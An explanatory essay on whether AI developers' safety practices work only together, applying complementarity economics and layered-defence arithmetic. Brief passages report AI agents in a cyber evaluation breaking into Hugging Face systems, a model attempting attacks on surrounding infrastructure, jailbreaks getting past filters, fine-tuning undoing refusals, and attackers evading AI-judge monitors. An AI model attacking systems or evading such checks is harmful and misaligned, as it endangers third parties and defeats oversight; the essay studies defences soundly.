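# Do AI developers' safety practices work only when adopted together?

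## What are the safety practices, and what does the bundle claim say?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. To keep these models from causing serious harm, developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test them for dangerous abilities, block harmful uses, guard against theft, widen access in stages and respond when something goes wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of this work is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

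Few developers carry out every safety practice well. A developer with four good practices out of six has much of the benefit if each one reduces harm by itself, but may have far less if they depend on each other. The bundle claim is that they do depend on each other, so that safety practices work mainly, or only, when adopted together.

### Six practices

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes three common approaches. Evaluators can compare a new model with an older one that they already judged safe. They can test for a specific skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or they can simulate much of an attack, give only some participants the model, and measure how many more succeed with it.

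Safeguards limit harmful use or behaviour of a model that people can already access. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter prompts and answers, and monitor use for signs of abuse. Refusal training is fairly shallow. In its report on mitigations, the Frontier Model Forum noted that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

That weakness is one reason for weight security, the protection of a model's trained parameters, or weights. Anyone who copies the weights can retrain the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, detailed logging and a rule that several people must approve access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* adds protection against insiders, such as giving staff only the access they need for their work.

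In a staged release, a developer gives access to a model step by step, often starting with vetted testers, so that problems can appear before everyone has it. Incident response is what the developer does once a problem appears. OpenAI describes a process in which automated monitoring, staff or users detect an incident, and staff then judge its severity, contain it, look for its root cause and check whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

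Governance here means only who may delay or stop a release, and on what information. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

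### One model, from training to the months after release

Developers connect these practices through a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which protections each finding requires. Anthropic (2026) described the principle behind its original framework as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance, the developer commits to stricter safeguards and security measures. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a person who helped develop the idea with the research organisation METR in 2023 recalled that it was meant to make a company hurry to build certain protections once it had declared a model unsafe to train without them.

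Suppose a developer is training a new model, and evaluators who test an early version see a jump in biology scores. They prepare a variant that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do, and give it good tools. In a simulated task, novices with the model complete far more of the steps towards a known biological weapon than novices with only a search engine, so the model has crossed a threshold.

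The framework now calls for security and safeguards before release. The security team restricts access to the weights and hardens the systems that hold them. The safeguards team builds filters for dangerous biology, and testers try to get around them. Both teams report to the executives who decide on the release. If the remaining risk is too high, the executives delay the release.

Suppose it is acceptable. The developer opens the model to a few vetted organisations, fixes the problems they find and then opens it to the public. Two months later, monitoring picks up a group of accounts using a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. Staff suspend the accounts, repair the filter and trace the cause. They add the jailbreak to the standard tests and reconsider whether their original risk assessment still holds. When engineers later give the model new tools, evaluators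 test it again.

OpenAI took a similar route with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI strengthened the protection of the weights, extended its monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

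By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it improved and tested the protections. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released the model on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions remained limited to a small group of testers.

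An earlier incident also shaped this release. AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and built a new test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of the test runs, while Astra never did.

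According to OpenAI's own account, evaluation results prompted the company to work on security and safeguards, and that work delayed the release. Because OpenAI changed both within the same few weeks, we can't tell from this account how much the better safeguards would have achieved without the tighter security, or the reverse.

### What developers have written down

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest comparison of the frameworks. It covers the twelve developers that had published one by December 2025, identifies nine common elements, and counts how many frameworks contain each. Eight of the nine fit the practices above. The ninth, a plan for updating the framework, appears in all twelve.

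| Practice | Element in METR's comparison | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Evaluation | Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Evaluation | Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| Safeguards | Deployment mitigations | 12 |
| Weight security | Model weight security | 11 |
| Governance | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
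| Governance | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Governance | Accountability | 12 |
| Staged release | No element of its own | – |
| Incident response | No element of its own | – |

Six developers' policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's contains four. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA describe safeguards but no capability thresholds that would trigger them.

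The link developers spell out most often is between thresholds and protections. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends a security level for each of several dangerous capabilities. It recommends level 2 for models that could meaningfully help with biological or chemical weapons, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The company thinks the whole field would have to adopt level 4 for that protection to work. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at its "High" threshold, and during development as well for a model at "Critical".

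Some developers' safeguards also depend on keeping the model weights secure. Magic, a company that builds coding models, wrote that the effectiveness of its safeguards is "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". G42, based in Abu Dhabi, designed its safeguard levels assuming that nobody has breached its development environment. Amazon explains that someone who stole the weights could remove the guardrails. METR makes the same point about safeguards in general.

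The protections are also linked to governance, because most of the policies include some promise to stop if the protections fall short. G42's promise is unusually precise. The company must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of safeguards, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security, since a model can be stolen before anyone releases it.

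Developers have written less about the last two practices in the chain. Microsoft mentions phased release as one of several safety measures, to use "as appropriate". Amazon lists incident response among its safeguards, and xAI says it may review an incident and use the lessons to change its risk management. OpenAI goes somewhat further and names investigations of serious incidents as one source for its risk assessments.

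These documents are evidence of what developers believe or have promised, but they do not measure whether one practice makes another more effective. The twelve are also not independent opinions. METR itself introduced the concept in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, so some of the resemblance probably comes from a shared template.

The "if" has also been hard to establish. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Several companies did much the same in 2025, according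 to Bengio and colleagues, after testing could not rule out that their models would help novices to develop biological weapons. Developers have thus often added safeguards because they were in doubt, and safeguards added for that reason depend less on a precise evaluation than the if-then scheme suggests.

METR's count includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. The current version still has a table of thresholds and protections, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The company now also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the added transparency but pointed out that the reports still rely largely on what the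 company says about itself.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strong version of the bundle claim is that a practice has no benefit on its own. This is nearly true of some pairs. For example, an evaluation does little to reduce harm if nobody with power over the release will act on the result. But a single practice that prevents some harm by itself is enough to refute the strong version as a general rule. Even in the case of stolen weights, which Magic raises, safeguards that do nothing against the thief still stop some people from misusing the model through the developer's own service.

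In the middle version of the claim, each practice is worth more when the others are in place. Economists call such practices complements. A practice adopted alone may still be useful, but less so than it would be alongside the others. This version matters most to developers and regulators, and it could well be false for some pairs of practices. For example, Microsoft describes layers of security that provide "redundancy in case some controls fail". When one layer backs up another, a developer that already has the first gains less from adding the second. Developers' own documents therefore contain arguments for and against this version.

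The weak version of the claim is only that a developer with one of the practices is likely to have the others. A list of which developers follow which practices is enough to check this, and the six frameworks with all nine of METR's elements fit it reasonably well. But rich companies may be able to afford every practice, and companies that copy the same template will end up with the same contents. Either would produce the pattern even if no practice made any other more valuable.

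A practice can be worth adopting because it prevents harm to the public or because it benefits the developer, for example by reassuring customers. The claim that practices work only together is about preventing harm. Developers probably base their decisions to adopt practices more on their own benefit, and what benefits them can differ from what prevents harm. Anthropic adds that the total risk depends on several developers at once, so one company's precautions may achieve little if its rivals take none. This dependence between companies could exist even if the practices within each company were independent of each other.

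There is no known direct test of the bundle claim on AI developers. A good test of the middle version would compare the harm that follows when developers have neither of two practices, only the first, only the second, or both. Such a test would be hard to run because there are perhaps a dozen developers to compare, the worst harms are rare, and companies tend to change several practices at once, as OpenAI did with Astra.

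The available evidence is indirect. Economic theory can describe what dependence between practices would look like and which data could reveal it. Researchers who study management practices in ordinary firms, or safety measures in hospitals and hazardous industries, can compare many more organisations and count outcomes, but those organisations do not train AI models. Incidents at AI developers are much more relevant, but there are few of them, and nobody can observe how the same incident would have gone with the missing practice in place. Records of which developers have adopted which practices are direct evidence only about the weak version of the claim.

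## What does it mean for practices to be complements?

The middle version of the bundle claim rests on the idea of complements. According to *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Ennen and Richter, 2009), Francis Edgeworth brought the idea into economics in 1881. The more common definition today, from price theory, is that two inputs are complements if a firm uses less of one when the other becomes more expensive. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) uses Edgeworth's broader definition, in which activities are complements if doing more of some raises the return to doing more of the others. That definition can cover practices that have no market price, such as a rule about who may stop a release.

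Economists often use calculus to find the best choice, which works well when a firm can adjust something in tiny steps, each bringing a smaller gain than the last. Organisational practices are seldom like this. For example, a company either guarantees its staff permanent jobs or it doesn't. In the 1960s Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott developed a mathematical method that only needs the options to be ordered, so that one counts as "more" than another. Topkis published the first results in 1978 and 1979, in two papers that the survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) cites as the origin of the method.

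Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made the idea widely known by applying it to factories. Many American manufacturers were replacing mass production with a flexible style that involved many products, close attention to quality and quick responses to the market. Firms that switched successfully had to change a great deal at once, according to the management scholars Porter and Siggelkow (2008) in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) reproduced many features of the switch in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, using a model of a single profit-seeking firm. Their main explanation was that the new practices supported each other. For instance, a machine that changes quickly between products is worth more to a firm that sells many products. By 1995 they had also applied the theory to the strategy and structure of one company,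 Lincoln Electric.

### The interaction between two practices

Suppose a firm can adopt practice A, practice B, both or neither. Write V(1,1) for the value it gets with both, V(1,0) with only A, V(0,1) with only B, and V(0,0) with neither. The interaction between A and B is then:

V(1,1) − V(1,0) − V(0,1) + V(0,0)

Adding B is worth V(1,1) − V(1,0) to a firm that already has A, and V(0,1) − V(0,0) to a firm that doesn't. The formula subtracts the second value from the first, so it measures how much more B is worth to a firm that has A. A and B are complements if the result is positive, substitutes if it is negative, and independent if it is zero.

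Swapping A and B does not change the result, although people often describe dependence as running one way. Magic, for example, wrote that its safeguards depend on keeping the model weights secure. If secure weights make safeguards more valuable by some amount, then safeguards make secure weights more valuable by the same amount. The two practices may still differ in how much each is worth alone.

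A manufacturer might consider flexible machines and a wider product range, each costing 30 a year. Either alone would bring in 10 a year, and the two together would bring in 100.

| Practices in place | Benefit | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the two | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The interaction is 100 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 80. The net payoffs give the same answer, 40 + 20 + 20 + 0 = 80, because each practice costs the same with or without the other, so the costs cancel. If having one team run both practices cut the total cost from 60 to 50, the interaction in net payoffs would rise to 90.

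A manufacturer that starts with neither practice and changes one thing at a time will never reach the better state, because adding either practice alone loses it 20. Mathematicians call such a position a local maximum because every small change makes things worse, even though a better position exists further away. Having both practices is also a local maximum, since dropping either one takes the manufacturer from 40 to −20.

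Complementary practices create this trap only if each one costs more than it brings in alone. If either practice alone brought in 35 instead of 10, the interaction would still be positive, at 30, but the first practice would earn a net 5 and the second would add another 35. The manufacturer would then reach a net 40 by adopting one practice at a time.

### More than two practices

With several practices, the corresponding property is supermodularity. A payoff is supermodular if no pair of practices has a negative interaction, whatever other practices the firm has. Equivalently, for any two sets of practices X and Y, adding the practices in X that are not in Y is worth at least as much to a firm that has all of Y as to a firm that has only the practices X and Y share. Adopting a whole set at once is therefore worth at least as much as the sum of what each practice would add alone, and more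 than that sum when the interactions are positive.

Milgrom and Roberts point out that one can check complementarity pair by pair, which makes it much easier to discuss, though it is still demanding to check. If a developer either has or lacks each of the six safety practices, there are 64 combinations and 15 pairs. Checking each pair against all 16 arrangements of the other four practices takes 240 checks. METR found only twelve developers with a published framework, so at least 52 of the 64 combinations have no developer in that group.

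The condition about other practices is easy to violate, as Porter and Siggelkow show with an example of three practices. Any one of them yields 1, any two yield 3 and all three yield 6, so each pair has an interaction of 1 with or without the third practice. If all three together yield 4 instead of 6, a firm still does best with all three. But once the third practice is in place, the interaction between the other two is 4 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −1, so two practices that are complements without the third become substitutes with it.

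They also describe a real case of this kind of dependence. A clothing chain gains little from daily deliveries if its shops order stock once a week. It gains more if the shops order daily, so frequent ordering and frequent delivery are complements. But they are complements only if the shops have a checkout system that records sales as they happen, because without it the staff don't know what to order each day.

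A study of two practices could miss an important dependence. As an extreme example, suppose three practices yield 100 together and nothing in any smaller combination. The interaction between the first two is then zero among firms that lack the third and 100 among firms that have it. A researcher who studied only firms without the third practice would conclude that the other two did not depend on each other.

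Most real sets of practices also include some substitutes. Better quality control, for example, leaves fewer faulty products for an after-sales service to deal with. The theory can handle a few substitutes. If a practice is a substitute for all the others, a researcher can treat its absence as the practice, and that absence then complements the rest. Milgrom and Roberts also show that the conclusions still hold if each substitute affects only one part of the firm. But even one pair of substitutes among the six practices is an exception to the middle version of the bundle claim.

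### What should follow if practices are complements

In the manufacturing example, a firm that chooses well has both practices or neither. A survey of similar firms would therefore find few with only one. The weak version of the bundle claim describes this clustering, which is likely but not certain when practices are complements. Suppose the machines cost only 5 and the wider range costs one firm 95. Adding the range to the machines would bring in only 90, so that firm does best with the machines alone.

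Porter and Siggelkow overlook this possibility in an otherwise careful discussion of mutual funds. Some fund companies manage investments themselves but leave the selling to others, and some do the reverse. They infer that doing one activity in-house does not make the other more worthwhile for every company. They may be right, but the same mixture would appear if the two activities were complements everywhere and some companies faced higher costs.

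Complementarity can also explain why partial reform fails. Between 1950 and 1990, Japan's income per head rose from an eighth of the American level to slightly above it, and many observers recommended that other countries copy Japanese management. Attempts to copy single practices often disappointed. Milgrom and Roberts argued that the practices belonged to a system. For example, large Japanese companies hired permanent staff only at the start of their careers, so a worker who lost a job in mid-career had little hope of finding a comparable one. This would have been a serious risk for workers, but the same companies also avoided dismissals. And if companies had regularly hired experienced people away from each other, a company that guaranteed jobs would have tended to lose its best staff and keep the rest. A foreign firm that copied only the job guarantee would have had this problem.

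In the numerical example, the copier falls from 0 to −20. Its managers may well conclude that the practice doesn't work, though they have learned only that it doesn't work alone.

Even managers who understand the whole system may have to introduce it in stages, and results can get worse before they get better. If the manufacturer makes one change a year, it loses 20 in the first year and earns 40 in every later year, so it is ahead by the end of the second. But Milgrom and Roberts warn that an early decline may lead managers to reconsider and drop the plan.

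The outcome therefore depends on who decides. If one department controls the machines, another controls the product range, and each takes the other's choice as given, neither will change first. An executive with authority over both can compare the payoff of 0 from adopting neither practice with the 40 from adopting both. Coordination helps even when the choices are poor. If each department tosses its own coin, the average payoff is zero, because half the time the firm ends up with only one practice. If both follow the same coin, the average is 20. Milgrom and Roberts prove the general result that random errors do less damage, on average, when they all go in the same direction.

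The last prediction is that a change in the cost of one practice can affect whether a firm adopts the other. Suppose the price of the machines falls from 30 to 5. The machines alone now bring a net gain of 5, so even a firm that changes one thing at a time will buy them. Once it has them, the wider range adds 90 and still costs 30, so the firm adopts that too. The reverse can also happen. If the machines later cost 95, the firm with both practices loses 25 a year. It cuts the loss to 20 by giving up the machines, and then to zero by giving up the wider range. Milgrom and Roberts compare this to a multiplier, in which each change makes the next more worthwhile.

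Something similar can happen between companies. If most large employers refuse to hire in mid-career, each employer's job guarantee is worth more to its staff. Economists use the term strategic complementarity for cases where one company doing more of something means the others gain more from doing the same. Companies may then get stuck in a situation they all like less than another, because none of them would gain by changing alone. Anthropic's point about rivals that take no precautions concerns this kind of dependence.

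### Useful, necessary or complementary

Two practices can both be good ideas without being complements, though people often say that such practices "go together." The following benefits, before any costs, show the difference.

| Relation between the practices | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both useful, independent | 0 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Both useful, substitutes | 0 | 40 | 50 | −30 |
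| Complements, neither necessary | 0 | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| Both necessary | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In every row, an organisation with both practices is better off than one with neither, so comparing thorough developers with careless ones would not reveal whether the practices depend on each other. Only organisations with just one of the practices can show which row applies, and complementarity makes those cases rare. This is a basic difficulty for the statistical tests that economists have tried on ordinary firms.

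The strong version of the bundle claim describes the bottom row, where a single practice achieves nothing. The middle version requires only a positive interaction, which the third row has. In that row, one practice alone gives a developer 40% of the full benefit, so it would be wrong to say that half-measures are worthless.

Practices can also be complements without being worth adopting. If each practice in the manufacturing example cost 60 instead of 30, the interaction would still be 80, but the firm would lose 20 a year with both and should adopt neither. Porter and Siggelkow cite research on American workplaces in which job rotation and self-managed teams seemed to complement each other, yet the two together had no significant effect on productivity because each was harmful by itself.

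Whether two practices are complements can also depend on what the researcher measures. Progressive, an American car insurer, tries to pay claims quickly so that fewer customers hire a lawyer. Contacting the customer a day sooner and settling the claim a day faster saves two days in total, so the two practices don't interact in their effect on time. They may still interact in their effect on profit, because customers notice a saved day much more when the process takes two days than when it takes two weeks. Similarly, two safety practices may interact in how much harm they prevent but not in how much they benefit the developer, and the predictions about adoption depend only on the developer's benefit.

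### Two objections

The most common complaint is that the theory gives no list of complements. Ennen and Richter, who reviewed 73 empirical studies, note that it offers little guidance on which parts of an organisation will be complements or under what conditions. Researchers therefore tend to infer the relationship from its effects. They risk circular reasoning if they explain the practices' joint success by calling them complements and then cite that success as evidence that they are.

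Ennen and Richter suggest that when a study fails to find an expected interaction, the researchers may not yet have understood all the factors at work. This can happen, as in the case of three practices that help only when adopted together. But the same defence can be made after any negative result, and a claim defended this way every time can never be shown to be wrong. The essay on Japan has some of this weakness. Milgrom and Roberts chose the practices of companies that had already succeeded. By the time they published, Japan was in a long recession, and they thought this might be partly because the same practices fit a changed environment less well. They may be right, but an account that can explain both the boom and the slump is hard to refute.

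The better reply is that the theory is meant to give only the conditions for complementarity and its consequences. The reasons why particular practices are complements have to come from knowledge of the activity. In the clothing chain, anyone who knows how shops order stock can predict, before collecting any data, that daily deliveries will achieve little where shops order weekly, and the data could then prove that prediction wrong. For AI safety practices, the equivalent knowledge is how an attack or accident would unfold and which practice would stop it at which point.

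The second complaint is that the predictions about adoption assume firms choose well, but managers may not know how strongly two practices interact. Siggelkow's *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes* (2002) uses a mathematical model to show that such mistakes do more harm with complements than with substitutes. A manager who invests too little in one practice lowers the return on its complement, and so has reason to invest too little in that as well. With substitutes, investing too little in one raises the return on the other, and extra investment there makes up for part of the mistake. The model also shows that systems of complements become more fragile as the interactions grow stronger, whereas systems of substitutes can become more stable.

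Practices can also change from substitutes to complements without managers fully realising it. In the 1980s the American fashion company Liz Claiborne could sell everything it made, and department stores placed binding orders at the start of each season. Clothes only had to arrive on time, and either faster design or faster communication with suppliers was enough to achieve that, so the two were substitutes. In the 1990s customers became less loyal and the stores wanted to reorder in small lots during the season. Speed became valuable, and the practices became complements because an improvement at one stage made improvements at the others worth more. According to Porter and Siggelkow, the company's managers did not fully realise that the relationships had changed, and this contributed to its decline. Porter and Siggelkow also warn against copying a pair of practices from a rival, because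 the two may be complements in the rival's business but substitutes in one's own.

One answer to this complaint is that managers do not need to know every interaction in advance if they can learn from results. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that a firm with limited knowledge should look for new gains close to whatever it has just expanded, because complements are most likely to produce gains there. Siggelkow concludes that firms should spend more on learning how complements interact than on learning how substitutes do. In his model, the case for rewarding divisions separately is also stronger when their products are substitutes than when they are complements.

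Learning of this kind works best where results come quickly, as when a clothing company sees its sales every season. A developer that guards against rare and very serious harm may go years without learning whether two of its practices depend on each other, and competition will not correct a mistake that has had no consequences yet. Its choice of safety practices may therefore reflect its managers' beliefs about the interactions more than the interactions themselves.

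## Which safety practices depend on each other, and which replace each other?

Whether two safety practices are complements or substitutes depends mainly on how harm gets past them. Two filters that check the same request can partly replace each other. But a filter on the public service can't replace protection of the model's weights, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

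Suppose people make 100 attempts to cause harm with a model, and all of them succeed if the developer does nothing. The developer can adopt two measures, each of which works 80% of the time.

### Three ways for harm to get through

The two measures may be layers on one path, so every attempt has to get past both. Either layer alone stops 80 of 100 attempts. If the layers fail independently, the second stops 16 of the 20 attempts that get past the first, for a total of 96. The interaction is 96 − 80 − 80 + 0 = −64, so the layers are substitutes. Adding a layer stops 80 attempts if the developer has none, but only 16 more if it already has one.

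Suppose the measures guard two alternative paths, and attackers take whichever is weaker. Guarding only one path stops nobody, because everyone uses the other. Guarding both stops 80 attackers. The interaction is +80, so the measures are complements.

Detection and response depend on each other. Monitoring detects 80 of the 100 attempts, and staff stop 80% of the attempts they hear about. Neither practice stops any attempts alone, because monitoring only detects them and staff can act only on those they hear about. Together they stop 64, so the interaction is +64.

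| How harm gets through | Stopped with neither | With either one alone | With both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past two layers on one path | 0 | 80 | 96 | −64 |
| By the weaker of two paths | 0 | 0 | 80 | +80 |
| When detection or response fails | 0 | 0 | 64 | +64 |

Layers are the only practices in this table that substitute for each other, but they also give the best protection. A negative interaction between measures is therefore no reason to drop one.

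Safety researchers often use "complementary" in a looser sense. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes layers of defence as "complementary, not substitutable", because each covers gaps that the others leave. The layers in the example do this, since the second catches 16 attempts that the first missed, but they are still substitutes in the economic sense. The Frontier Model Forum also writes of "complementary layers", but it adds that a model with better-trained behaviour might need fewer restrictions on access, which would make training and access restrictions substitutes.

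### Weakest links and O-rings

Economists have studied similar structures since at least Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which asks what happens when several people contribute to something that benefits them all. The smallest contribution determines how much everyone benefits under the weakest-link rule, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

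Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security and illustrates them with a city's defences. If attackers can choose where to climb a wall, the city is as safe as the wall's lowest point. If there are several walls, one behind another, it is as safe as the highest one. Suppose two builders can each contribute one unit of effort or none. Under the weakest-link rule, a unit from only one builder gives no safety and a unit from both gives 1, so the interaction is +1. Under the best-shot rule, a unit from either builder gives 1 and a second unit adds nothing, so the interaction is −1.

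Alternative paths follow the weakest-link rule. Varian's results suggest that two teams guarding such paths may both settle at any common level of effort up to the one that suits the less motivated team, because neither gains by working harder than the other. When effort is a greater burden for some people than for others, adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone for whom the burden is high. But the rule also discourages free riding, since anyone who does less than the others directly lowers the result. Varian finds that if everyone has the same burden and benefits, the best outcome they can reach by choosing separately is also the best for the group.

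Detection and response fit the model in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component out of thousands, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. The model assumes that a product keeps its full value only if workers complete every task properly, and that their mistakes are independent. Expected output therefore depends on the workers' success rates multiplied together.

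Because the success rates of the tasks multiply, doing one task well is more valuable when the others also go well. If staff stop 80% of the attempts they detect, raising detection from 80% to 90% stops 8 more attempts out of 100. If they stop only 20%, the same improvement stops 2 more. Kremer concludes that firms with skilled workers in most tasks will pay the most for skill in the remaining one. By the same reasoning, a developer with a good response team has the most to gain from good monitoring.

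A safety process with many steps can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If staff must detect a problem, judge it correctly, reach someone with authority, contain the problem and repair the cause, and each step works 80% of the time, they succeed in only 33 cases out of 100. Kremer assumes that a firm cannot make up for poor work by adding more workers, but safety teams sometimes can. Two independent monitors that each notice 80% of harmful attempts will together notice 96%. If staff stop 80% of the attempts that are noticed, adding the second monitor raises the share stopped from 64% to 77%. The monitors are substitutes for each other, but the value of each depends on how well staff respond.

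### When attackers cannot switch

The +80 interaction for alternative paths holds only if attackers can move freely between them. If half the attackers can use only one path and half only the other, each guard alone stops 40, both together stop 80, and the interaction is zero. If half of the attackers on each path can switch, each guard alone stops 20 and the interaction is +40. The interaction therefore grows with the share of attackers who can switch paths.

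Some attackers might try both paths in turn. They fail only if both guards hold, which happens in 64 cases out of 100, so the interaction is +64. Others may give up. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the cost of attack, as a share of the attacker's stake, exceeds the cost of defence as a share of the defender's stake. A guard on one path can then be useful alone, provided the other path is already too expensive for most people.

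### When layers fail together

The figure of 96 for two layers assumes they fail independently. Bengio and colleagues even define defence in depth as several layers of independent safeguards. But independence is hard to achieve, and few people measure it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

The benefit of combining safety techniques depends heavily on whether they fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail in one case in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

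Dung and Mai examined which of seven adverse conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for making models behave as intended. The three cheapest techniques, including the standard method of training a model on human ratings of its answers, share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaved well in training but generalised badly to new situations. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It identifies weaknesses that the techniques might share but does not estimate how often they would fail together.

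*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly measured joint failures of safety layers. It tested the layers on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. Some layers were "judges", language models that read an action and decide whether to allow it. Another was a set of 174 fixed rules that check the text for suspicious patterns.

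| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught about 5 additional dangerous actions out of every 100 and the rules caught about 9, even though the rules were less accurate when used alone. Improving a layer can also be pointless if another layer already catches the same actions. Extra rules for cloud systems noticeably reduced the rule layer's miss rate, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges would have missed.

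Both pairs are strong substitutes. The interaction is about −84 for the two judges and −77 for the rules and a judge. Layers on one path can't have a positive interaction in this count unless one layer changes how well the other works. Together they stop the sum of what each stops alone, minus the attempts both would stop, so the interaction is the negative of that overlap. Shared weaknesses make the overlap larger. If two layers each stop 80% of attempts and always fail on the same ones, they stop only 80% together, and their interaction is −80 instead of the −64 it would be if they failed independently.

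Yang's figures come from a fixed set of actions, with no attacker adapting to the layers. On one unfamiliar set of cases, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, and someone who knew the rules could presumably evade them more often. The rules and judges might no longer be independent if an attacker searched for actions that get past both.

People build shared weaknesses into systems without meaning to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same software. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. AI models also share errors. In a study of twelve models, combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent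 errors.

If some attempts exploit a weakness that every layer shares, adding more layers with that weakness won't stop them. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a formal framework for such guardrails, derives this limit. If 5 in 100 attempts defeat every layer because of a shared weakness, adding more layers with that weakness can't be relied on to bring the total below 5. The developer has to remove the shared weakness, for example by using models from different suppliers or models trained on different data.

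### When someone outside acts on a warning

Detection can stop attempts even if the developer doesn't respond, as long as someone else does. Suppose a developer publishes the problems it finds but does nothing about them, and customers, governments or other companies act in time on a quarter of them. Detection alone then stops 20 attempts instead of none. If outsiders add nothing once the developer responds itself, the two measures together still stop 64, so the interaction falls from +64 to +44.

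Outsiders can also detect attempts. Researchers, journalists and users may report 25 of the 100 attempts to a developer that does no monitoring, and its staff would stop 20 of those. If monitoring would have found all of these cases, the interaction falls further, to 64 − 20 − 20 = +24. The practices are still complements, but some attempts are now stopped even when a developer has only one of them. This requires outsiders to be able to see the findings or reach someone at the company who will listen.

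Yang encountered this dependence when scoring the judges, which could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Whether a referral prevents harm depends on whether a person is there to review it, and Yang could not tell this from the data. Yang therefore scored the results twice, once counting referrals as preventing harm and once counting them as failing to. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on which scoring was used.

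### When the count of harm changes

An engineer might instead compare the same two layers by ratio. The first cuts successful attacks from 100 to 20 and the second from 20 to 4, so each divides the harm by five. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal steps, the second layer has the same effect as the first and the interaction is zero. Measures that block alternative paths remain complements on this scale, as do detection and response, because either measure alone still leaves all 100 attempts successful.

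For harms that add up, such as fraud, the number of people spared measures the public benefit better than a logarithmic scale does. The first layer spares 80 people and the second spares 16, but the logarithmic scale would rate the two layers equally.

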